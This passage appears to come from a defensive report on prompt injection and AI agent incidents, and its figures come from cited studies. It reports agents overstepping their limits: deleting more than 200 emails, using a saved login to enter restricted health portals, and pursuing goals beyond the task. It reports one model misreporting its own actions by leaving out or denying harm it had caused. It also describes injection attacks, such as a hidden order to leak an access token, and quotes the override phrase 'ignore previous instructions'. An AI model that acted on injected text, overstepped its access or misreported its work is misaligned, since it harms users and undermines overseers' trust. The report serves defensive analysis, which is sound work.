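These are large improvements, although the attacker in the competition scenarios was GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had trained against. Someone with a different approach might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never explored. On the other hand, GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.6 repeatedly, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards outside the model. In harder tests, which used strong attacks and kinds of task left out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every set and 89% in the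 set where it did best.

### Filters, approvals and checks on tools

Filters check text for injections before it reaches the model. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters based on AI models catch more rewordings but still miss some. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

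A filter that catches 95% of attacks is still useful against someone who sends the same email to thousands of people, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard that keeps a hijacked agent from accessing a bank account.

Asking the user to approve each action is less safe than it seems, because people who see many requests start approving them out of habit. Kolluri and colleagues found that an agent that needed approval for every consequential action asked for it about three times on average when posting a comment or upvoting a post on a simulated version of GitLab, a site for software projects. Few people would read every request carefully. Even experts make mistakes when they are tired. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

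Some companies are moving away from constantly asking users for approval. In 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several plans, so a classifier now makes many decisions that users used to make. This may well be safer than relying on a user who always clicks "yes", but the classifier can also be wrong.

Designers should save people's attention for the actions that matter. Tallam and Miller propose that an agent read low-risk data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and get strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Kolluri and colleagues let the user vouch for a whole email, so that a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. This saves time but makes each approval riskier, since a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email approves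 that too.

A builder can also limit which tools the agent has. One defence that Costa and colleagues tested asks the model to discard the tools it won't need before it starts a task. This reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool. For example, an agent that has to email a summary must keep the email tool that an attacker needs to steal data.

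### Whether injection can ever be eliminated

In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that developers might never fully prevent prompt injection, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI took a similar position the same month, comparing injection to online scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

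The results of 2026 show that attacks have become rarer and more difficult. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios, and no attack succeeded in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with safeguards on. These results are compatible with both statements from December 2025, although some now find those statements too pessimistic. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that robustness "remains far from solved".

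A more useful question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI wants people to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Colleagues fall for scams too, yet companies still let them send emails and make payments. Demanding perfection from an agent would seem unreasonable if it were harder to fool than the person it replaced.

The comparison between agents and employees is imperfect because an agent has many identical copies. A scammer who fools one employee has to start again with the next, but an injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands with the same setup. However, a developer who discovers an attack can fix every copy at once, which is impossible with people. Average success rates are therefore not enough to judge the risk from a single undiscovered attack.

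The pessimists are probably right that models can't be made immune to injection, but an attacker who fools a model doesn't necessarily gain anything. CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding actions to a plan, even if the text fools the model that reads it. For a narrow task with clear rules, a builder can prevent most of the harm from injection without preventing injection itself. This is much harder for a general assistant that people expect to act on whatever it reads, and the quality of the model matters most there.

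### Choosing defences for an invoice agent

Suppose a company with 200 regular suppliers wants an agent to read invoices that arrive by email, match them to purchase orders, schedule payments and answer suppliers' questions. The agent has to read untrusted content, use private data and take actions, so it breaks the Rule of Two. The worst outcomes are a payment to a criminal and a leak of one supplier's prices to another. When designing the agent, the company can assume that an attacker controls every model that reads an email.

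The builder should first split the work. One model reads each invoice and fills in a form with four fields: supplier number, order number, invoice number and amount. It has no other tools and can't load images or open links. Ordinary software rejects any entry that isn't a valid number, so the form can't carry an instruction from the invoice to the rest of the system.

The form also has no field for a bank account. Ordinary software, with no model involved, looks up the supplier's account in the company's own records. It schedules the payment only if the order exists, the amount matches and nobody has already paid the invoice. An attacker who controls the reading model can at worst make the company pay a real supplier too early for a real order, which the company can usually sort out with a phone call.

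Criminals often try to change the account details instead, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. When a supplier asks to change its account, an employee should confirm the request by calling a number already on file. This protects against forged emails whether they target a person or a model.

A separate model answers suppliers' questions. A model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads, so this one can access only the records of the supplier it is answering. The software sends replies only to the address on file, so if someone impersonates a supplier, the real supplier receives the answer. If the supplier itself sends an injection, the model can reveal only what that supplier is already entitled to know. The software must start a new session for each supplier and keep no shared memory, or text from one supplier could affect the answers to another.

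The steps are the same for every invoice, so a programmer can write the plan once and the company doesn't need all of CaMeL for this. CaMeL would be more useful if employees gave the agent a different request each time.

An employee handles only the exceptions, such as a new supplier or an amount that doesn't match. If the company receives 400 invoices a month and 30 are exceptions, the employee examines one or two on a typical working day, which leaves time to check each one properly. An employee who had to approve all 400 would soon do it out of habit. The approval screen should show the original invoice beside the company's own records, without a model's summary, which an attacker could have influenced.

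The company should still choose a model that has done well against adaptive attacks, and it can add a filter if the filter rarely blocks real invoices. With this design, the choice of model and the filter mainly reduce false exceptions and misleading replies. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may expose them. A run of rejected forms from one sender would be a good reason to investigate.

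The design is less convenient because the agent can't agree to split a payment or follow a supplier's note about an unusual discount, so those cases go to the employee. The design also doesn't protect against a supplier who overcharges within the limits of a real order, or an employee who approves a fraudulent exception. The company faced both risks before it had an agent and needs ordinary audits to deal with them.

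## Counting attempts and serious incidents since 2025

How much a company should spend on protecting a system like the invoice agent depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The published figures are hard to reconcile because words such as "attack" and "incident" cover four different things. For example, one group of researchers confirmed more than 15,000 injections on the web, while another found only two injections among 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm, and both can be right.

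| What people count | Example | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | An instruction hidden in a web page | More people are trying, whether or not any agent obeys |
| Vulnerabilities | The catalogue entry for EchoLeak | Products have more flaws, or more people are looking for them |
| Demonstrations | A researcher makes an assistant leak test data | Researchers are publishing more working attacks |
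| Harm | A company loses its customers' data | More people are suffering losses, or more are reporting them |

A rise in attempts, vulnerabilities or demonstrations is only indirect evidence for the common claim that attackers account for a growing share of serious AI incidents, because that claim is about harm.

### Instructions planted on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, reviewed all 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections. About half the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

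The 12,075 injections found in Common Crawl, about ten per million addresses, came from only 285 of the 24.8 million sites searched.

Site operators had planted 78% of the injections themselves, often to deter bots. A total of 4,093 injections were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and another 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by getting any AI to include a particular phrase in its reply. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as an offensive use, but such text is mainly aimed at programs that copy websites, so many site owners may see it as self-defence. Only 13 injections were attempts to steal data.

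The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A successful injection might only have made the model print random numbers.

In April 2026, Google reported that malicious injections on the web had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of injections, then had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. They counted attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious, but not pranks, advertising or efforts to deter bots.

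Google did not publish the counts behind the 32% rise, so it could be an increase from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. If it did not, a larger snapshot could explain the whole rise.

Google found little sophistication, and mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. The security company Forcepoint found no coordinated campaigns either. However, Forcepoint's researchers thought that identical templates on several sites suggested organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Site owners copying one another's bot deterrents would also produce this pattern. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and most of those injections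 came from the sites' own operators.

These scans could not cover private email or company documents, where an attacker can target a specific victim, so they would have missed the email used in EchoLeak.

### Attacks on agents that read GitHub

Attackers have more to gain on GitHub, where many projects run agents that hold passwords and can execute commands. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive in full. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI. Of these, 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one per 3.3 million items searched.

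Hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 cases per million new issues and proposed changes in four months. This does not show that attacks doubled, because two thirds of the hidden texts were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents, and those messages grew fivefold over the same period. The 43 attacks are too few to reveal much of a trend.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 sought the agent's passwords or other secrets. In nine, the text named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first. One bug report, filed in July 2026 with Google's Gemini CLI project, contained a hidden order telling the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it. Other attacks were petty. One account planted the same text in eleven of its own repositories, asking any visiting agent to follow the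 account and star its projects.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no attack worked once software had removed the hidden comments.

The study also shows that an automated count can greatly overstate the number of attacks. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels and found another 11 attacks that it had labelled as something else. The classifier's count was about 24 times the reviewers' total of 43.

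Nakibly and Babo's census excludes some attacks that did real damage. They count only hidden text that addresses an AI agent, so the attacks on Cline and Nx, which both used visible titles, would not have qualified.

### Why a severity score is not a measure of harm

News stories often call a flaw "critical" because of its score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The person scoring a flaw answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs an account, special conditions or the victim's help, and how much the attacker could read, alter or disable. A formula turns the answers into the score.

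Those questions don't cover how many people lost anything. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3 but found no affected customers. The scoring system has an optional adjustment for known exploitation, but published scores usually omit it. A high score is a good reason to fix a flaw quickly, before anyone is harmed.

Serious harm can also occur without a score. If a company gives an agent the password to its live database and the agent deletes the wrong table, the software may have worked as its makers intended, so there may be no flaw to catalogue.

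*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several catalogued flaws in AI agents, including EchoLeak and others in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. But it says that AI security research has so far produced relatively few documented operational incidents, and that attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. That preference is plausible, but the two studies cited for it date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies used agents. The cost of attacking an agent has probably changed since then.

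### Demonstrations and real losses

The clearest attempt to separate demonstrations from harm is a public registry run by the security company Enkrypt AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes its 487 records, which cover events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The registry records harm only if a real party suffered a consequence. If a researcher makes a live product leak test data, that counts as a demonstration, and the registry classifies EchoLeak this way.

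| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of the records in Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) but under 3% of the harm. A count of all records therefore mostly reflects how much security researchers publish rather than who gets attacked, as the registry's website notes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, and none of those 75 involved real harm.

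Real harm occurred in 81 of those 336 records. Kumar and colleagues report that 44 of the 81, slightly more than half, were attacks or misuse in the wild, and 34 had no attacker. The other three began as disclosures or demonstrations. The 44 include cases where people misused their own agents as well as cases where outsiders hijacked someone else's, so the figure doesn't show how much harm hijacking causes.

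Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they label it. They also warn against using their counts to estimate how often agents fail or whether failures are becoming more common.

### How ROGUE-AI chose its incidents

A second catalogue comes from ROGUE-AI, a system described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The system collects reports of agent incidents, recreates them and tests whether the reported cause produces the harm.

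An event counted if an agent's use of a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. This includes real losses, demonstrations on products that people can use, attacks described in threat reports, and incidents during AI companies' own tests. AI agents found 253 such events, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in six rounds of web searches.

Other AI agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account of what went wrong. They confirmed 168 reports and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. They could not confirm seven others, and two more conflicted with the sources. One of those two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

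That left 244 verified incidents, of which 199 met the remaining conditions. The agent's own decision had to cause the harm, and the researchers had to be able to recreate the event without training a model. They excluded failures of a vendor's infrastructure. They also excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, so the count omits weaponisation, such as the espionage and extortion campaigns run with Claude Code.

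Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third decided the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. One of the researchers then checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every attacker and root cause label.

The most common root cause was an untrusted instruction, meaning that an agent obeyed text from a source such as a web page, email or document. It accounted for 82 of the 199 incidents (41%), while every other cause accounted for fewer than 30 incidents.

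### Ten attackers in 72 harmful incidents

The 41% figure can overstate the danger of prompt injection to people who use agents, because 76 of the 82 cases were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. Real harm outside tests occurred in 72 of the 199 incidents. Only two of those were prompt injections, while eight involved another kind of attacker and 62 involved no attacker.

Wang and colleagues do not name the two injections. The February 2026 attack on Cline is a strong candidate, because it put unwanted software on users' computers. The other may be a theft they recreated, in which someone posted a message in Morse code, the chatbot Grok relayed it, and another agent moved funds out of a cryptocurrency wallet. Both identifications are uncertain. Wang and colleagues may have attributed the Grok case to persuasion in conversation, which they label separately. Kumar and colleagues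 classify what looks like the Cline incident as a vulnerability disclosure, so other researchers may not have counted it as an attack in the wild either.

Most of the 72 incidents are better described as accidents than as autonomous misbehaviour, although in ten the agent pursued its goal beyond the scope of its task. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as a live system that it took for a test copy. In another 21, it took a drastic step that a company would normally require a person to approve. One assistant running on OpenClaw had been told only to suggest which emails its user might delete. It lost that instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

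The finding that attackers were rare seems fairly robust to labelling errors. A model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels, and in 66 of them it gave the same answer on whether there was an attacker. Even if the six disputed cases were all attacks that the first labels had missed, 56 of the 72 would still have had no attacker. The check was not fully independent, because the same model had settled disagreements in the first round.

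### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

A news report usually blames an incident on something specific, but a single rerun can't show that the blame is right. Wang and colleagues therefore built two versions of each incident, identical except that one lacked the blamed hazard. They call the second version a matched control. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

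*effect* = P(harm when the hazard is present) − P(harm when the hazard is absent)

In an experimental version of the Replit incident, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests wipes the live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. If agents destroy data only in the first version, the cause is that the tests share the live database.

AI agents built the replications, and a model from a different company reviewed each one. Ordinary code then checked files, databases and sent mail for evidence of harm. The researchers didn't trust the agents' own accounts of what happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

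Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each version of a replication, with and without the hazard. Depending on the model, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. One replication was based on an OpenAI agent's access to Australian government health portals, which led to a government investigation in September 2026. In that replication, the five models used a browser's saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 control sessions.

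The researchers exposed the agent to a known hazard every time, so these percentages are evidence about what causes agents to fail, not estimates of how often they fail in daily use.

ROGUE-AI reports reproducing 89% of its 108 replications, counting a replication as reproduced if even one session caused harm. The five current models caused harm in 57, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32. Another 39 were reproduced later. Of these, 23 needed only an older or weaker model, so they describe mistakes that the current models did not make. The other 16 needed changes, such as more time for the agent or a product detail missing from the original report.

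Twelve replications never produced harm, including the one for EchoLeak. Microsoft confirmed and fixed EchoLeak, so the failed replication doesn't cast doubt on the original vulnerability. The model may have improved, or the replication may lack something that made the original attack work.

### Injections did less harm than other attacks

The replications also allow a rough comparison between kinds of incident. The table shows how often each model caused harm, as a percentage of the sessions that contained the hazard.

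| Model | No attacker | Any attacker | Untrusted instruction | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20 | 16 | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24 | 26 | 9 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31 | 32 | 22 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29 | 37 | 28 | 67 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that, on all five models, replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with untrusted instructions. But taking all kinds of attacker together, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one, although the difference was tiny for two of them. Malicious components, such as a skill or tool that the user had installed, were the most dangerous.

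The figures for untrusted instructions are low partly because the attacks were old. Twelve replications reused published exploits against real products and caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. AI companies have had time to train their models against such exploits. Attackers who revise the text for a particular model succeed much more often, as the adaptive tests of 2026 showed.

Wang and colleagues tested defences on about half of the replications. Most of these defences came from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. They also altered some of the tests to get around the defence, for example by moving data to an address that wasn't on a blocklist. The table adds up their results for the five models.

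| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as blocklists and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Tracking where data came from, which is also how CaMeL works, held up best. The perfect result for confirmation is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated user approved only actions the task called for and never tired of checking. Checks on tools failed mostly when they relied on the form of an action and the altered test changed that form.

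The details of an approval check can greatly affect how often an attack causes harm. In a replication where a tool's description changes after the user has approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval covered the tool's name, and in none of 16 sessions when the software compared the description with the approved version at every call.

For hazards without an attacker, the researchers added a warning to every tool's output, naming the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would delete the live database. They tested this on replications where the models nearly always caused harm. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in 62% or fewer. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the rate at 67% or more. Such warnings help with known hazards, but someone has to notice a hazard before they can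 write the warning, and the people in these incidents had not noticed theirs.

The results may also depend on the simulated setting. When Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in two real products, Codex and Claude Code, each product caused harm in only one of the ten. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, only six of the rebuilt versions matched the originals on whether the incident would repeat.

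### Whether attackers' share is rising

Incidents with an attacker became more common in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, but their share fell because incidents without one grew much faster.

| | 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | 50 (79%) | 59 (43%) |
| Without an attacker | 13 (21%) | 77 (57%) |
| All eligible incidents | 63 | 136 |

The second column covers only ten months. Incidents with an attacker rose about 42%, from 4.2 to 5.9 per month, while incidents without one rose about sevenfold, from 1.1 to 7.7 per month.

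This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that attackers cause a growing share of incidents. Researchers' demonstrations make up 88 of the 109 incidents with an attacker, so the first row mainly reflects how many attacks researchers published. The claim is about serious harm, and only a small minority of the 72 harmful incidents involved an attacker. Wang and colleagues don't divide those 72 by year, so we can't tell from them whether the attackers' share was growing.

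Far more people were also using agents in 2026. If each agent has the same small chance of deleting the wrong files, ten times as many agents will cause about ten times as many accidents. The number of attacks depends more on how many people decide to mount them and what they expect to gain. Attacks can therefore make up a smaller share of incidents even as they become more frequent and more harmful.

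### What the MIT tracker counts

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the reports in the AI Incident Database, provides the best-known evidence that malicious actors account for a growing share of incidents. It attributes 35% of incidents in the full dataset to them, but 57% of those reported in 2025. The full dataset includes 2025, so the share across earlier years must be below 35%.

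This is a large increase, but little of it seems to involve hijacked agents. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the dataset is making deepfake videos. Faking a celebrity video to sell a worthless investment is a misuse of AI, but it doesn't require an agent, and most such cases don't involve a hijacked or weaponised agent in the sense used here.

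According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents linked to fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. In its summary of the current dataset, malicious actors are still the largest group and about half of all incidents are intentional. The summary has no separate percentage for 2026, so it can't show whether the rise has continued.

All of these percentages include less serious incidents, so a minor scam counts as much toward the 57% as a ruinous one. The tracker's charts have a severity filter, and the MIT AI Risk Repository offers a ready-made search for incidents in which malicious actors caused severe or catastrophic harm. But its written findings do not include the share of severe incidents that involve malicious actors.

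Filtering by severity would make the comparison fairer, but the ratings would still depend on reports that volunteers submit. A language model assigns the ratings, and it agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The comparison would also need to separate fraud from attacks on agents, or deepfakes will dominate the result again.

Counting incidents also makes weaponisation look smaller than counting victims would, because one attacker can use agents against many targets at once. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the espionage campaign run with Claude Code as one incident with 34 reports, although the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations. The hacker who breached about 100 companies with Cairn could also count as one incident, the same as a person losing one folder of photos.

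### Which version of the claim survives

There is good evidence that malicious people accounted for a growing share of reported AI incidents up to 2025, if the count includes every kind of AI. Most of the growth came from fraud, much of which probably used generated video, voices and images.

There is no good evidence that hijacking causes a growing share of serious harm. Wang and colleagues found 72 harmful incidents, of which two were prompt injections. Attackers were involved in eight others, and in some of those they exploited malicious components, but all ten make up only 14% of the total. Attackers' share of the incidents in their whole catalogue also fell.

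Weaponisation is harder to judge. Anthropic and Google have documented more such operations in 2026 than in 2025, with less human involvement, but no one has tracked their share of all serious incidents over time. ROGUE-AI excludes them, the MIT tracker mixes them with scams, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading trends into their registry. Attackers account for more than half of the agent-caused harm in that registry, which includes misuse by an agent's own user, but for only a seventh in ROGUE-AI, which leaves such misuse out. Other differences between the two collections must explain part of that gap, but it still suggests that weaponisation may do more harm than hijacking.

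Attacks involving agents appear to be increasing in number, but their share of serious agent incidents is unknown and may be falling. Anyone protecting an agent today should take accidents at least as seriously as attacks. Limiting what the agent can delete, spend or send reduces the risk from both.

### How missing reports could change the answer

All of these counts depend on someone noticing an incident and making it public, so hijacking is probably more under-reported than accidental deletion. An owner whose database disappears notices at once and may complain online. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak might see only a broken image, and a company that later finds its data for sale may never learn that an assistant leaked it.

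Attacks would have to become public far less often than accidents to outnumber them. ROGUE-AI contains 62 harmful incidents without an attacker and ten with one, including two prompt injections. If half of all harmful accidents become public, attackers would cause as many incidents as accidents do only if about one in 12 of their attacks became public. Prompt injections alone would match the accidents only if one in 62 became public. A rate of one in 12 seems possible for quiet data theft. One in 62 is less likely, though no evidence rules it out.

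Accidents go unreported too. A company has little reason to announce that its agent deleted something, especially if the company had a backup. An agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake can be as hard to spot as a hijacked one.

Changes in reporting could also distort the trend. Journalists paid far more attention to runaway agents in 2026, which may have brought out accidents that would have gone unreported a year earlier. If so, some of the apparent fall in attackers' share comes from people reporting more accidents.

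The law does little to fill these gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting rules. California's law covers a short list of extreme events, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a frontier model. A leak of a company's plans by a hijacked assistant would probably not qualify. The European Union's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but it leaves out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, unlike industries such as aviation.

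Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But Pustozerova and colleagues explain that it has postponed its main requirements for those systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. They also point out that companies need to keep logs for only six months. If an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's memory and waits longer than that, the logs showing how it got there may be gone before anyone investigates.
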